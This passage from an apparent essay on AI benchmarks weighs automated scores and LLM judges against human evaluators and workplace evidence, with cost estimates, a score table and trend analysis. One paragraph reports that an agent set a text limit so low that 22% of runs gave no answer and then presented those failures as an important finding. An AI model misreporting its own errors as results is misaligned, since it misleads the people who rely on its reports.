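People can also judge by appearances. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how well the evaluators judge work as a paying client would. Evaluators spend an average of 11.4 minutes on a project, which is long enough to notice a truncated video but perhaps not a wrong measurement deep in a technical drawing.

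Human judging is slow, but it may no longer be the most expensive part of a test. Three evaluators each spending 11.4 minutes per project on 240 projects need about 137 hours in total per agent, which costs nearly $7,000 at an assumed wage of $50 an hour. The Center's spending limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project, so running the agent could have cost up to $36,000.

Human judges are still too slow for training. One evaluator would need 19,000 hours, or more than nine working years, to judge 100,000 attempts.

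### Evidence from workplaces

There is much less evidence from actual use, and it rarely involves the same models and tasks as a benchmark. METR's maintainer study refers to an early 2025 METR experiment in which open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI. The result surprised METR and other experts because the leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. If about half of the passing patches needed more work, the slowdown is easier to understand, because a developer has to read each patch, find what is wrong and fix it. The experiment is weak evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026.

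In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic reported that the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in one day, which would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. This is a customer's account in the seller's announcement, and companies are unlikely to publicise their failed attempts. Still, Fable 5 failed most of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 3.0 and the Remote Labor Index that summer, and neither result would lead a reader to expect such a saving. An agent that fails most of a hard benchmark can still be very valuable on a large job that suits it.

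In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models as agents on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

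One of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes shows why the missing 35% matters. In a small experiment on other AI models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Even if most of the report was correct, a reader who trusted it would have learned something false about those models.

Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step, which is small but direct evidence from real work. Removing tasks also affects the score. If designers remove each task that agents master, the average on the rest can stay low while agents take over more of the work.

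In November 2026, Hong found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. This fits Epoch's polling, which found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for part of a task (mentioned in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*).

### Can a biased score still track progress?

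An automated score can be much too high and still be useful. If unit tests doubled every agent's measured success rate, the ranking would stay the same, and a 50% improvement would still appear as 50%. METR accepts that benchmarks can help to compare models, and objects only to reading a score as the share of real issues an agent could resolve.

Rankings are fairly reliable. The Center for AI Safety's LLM judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, even though it gave the newer models roughly two or three times the scores people gave them. Readers can also use Anthropic's November table to compare the Remote Labor Index with two cheaper benchmarks. The OSWorld 2.1 scores include partial credit.

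| Model | OSWorld 2.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3% | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2% | 45.5% | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5% | 42.8% | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5% | 32.4% | 17.9% |

FrontierCode ranks the four models in the same order as the Remote Labor Index, and OSWorld swaps only the last two. Four models is a small sample, though, and the lower three are only about eight freelance projects apart. Fable 5.2 comes first on all three benchmarks, but its lead varies. It beats Opus 5.5 by two points on OSWorld and four on FrontierCode, while completing almost twice as many freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index.

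The evidence on trends is more mixed. METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. This doesn't necessarily mean the tests were becoming less informative, because the acceptance rate would also have risen more slowly if maintainers had always accepted the same share of passing patches. The five models' scores rose by roughly 28 points a year, so if that share had stayed at a little over half, after the adjustment, the acceptance rate would have risen about 12 points a year more slowly, which is close to METR's result.

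METR's results cover five models, too few to establish that the acceptance rate is rising more slowly than the benchmark score. The acceptance rate rose faster than the score on scikit-learn's tasks and much more slowly on Sphinx's. When METR included only models that had led the field at their release, the difference between the two rates of increase shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

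The discount clearly changed for the LLM judge used with the Remote Labor Index. The judge's scores were about right on average for the older models but two to three times too high for the newer ones. Between the two groups, the success rate rose by about four points when people graded the work and by about 15 when the judge did. Someone who relied on the judge would have ranked the models well but greatly overestimated how fast they were improving.

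Scores on a benchmark can also get too close to the maximum to show much further improvement. In February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was already 80.9%, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed about 4% of the freelance projects. The best Remote Labor Index score later rose by 37 points, but the SWE-bench Verified score could rise by at most about 19.

An automatic scorer is therefore safer for ranking models of the same generation than for measuring progress across generations, unless people check some of its scores each time. For the Remote Labor Index, three evaluators could judge a random sample of 100 projects in about 19 hours each. That sample would be large enough to show that an automatic score of 18% should have been closer to 8%.
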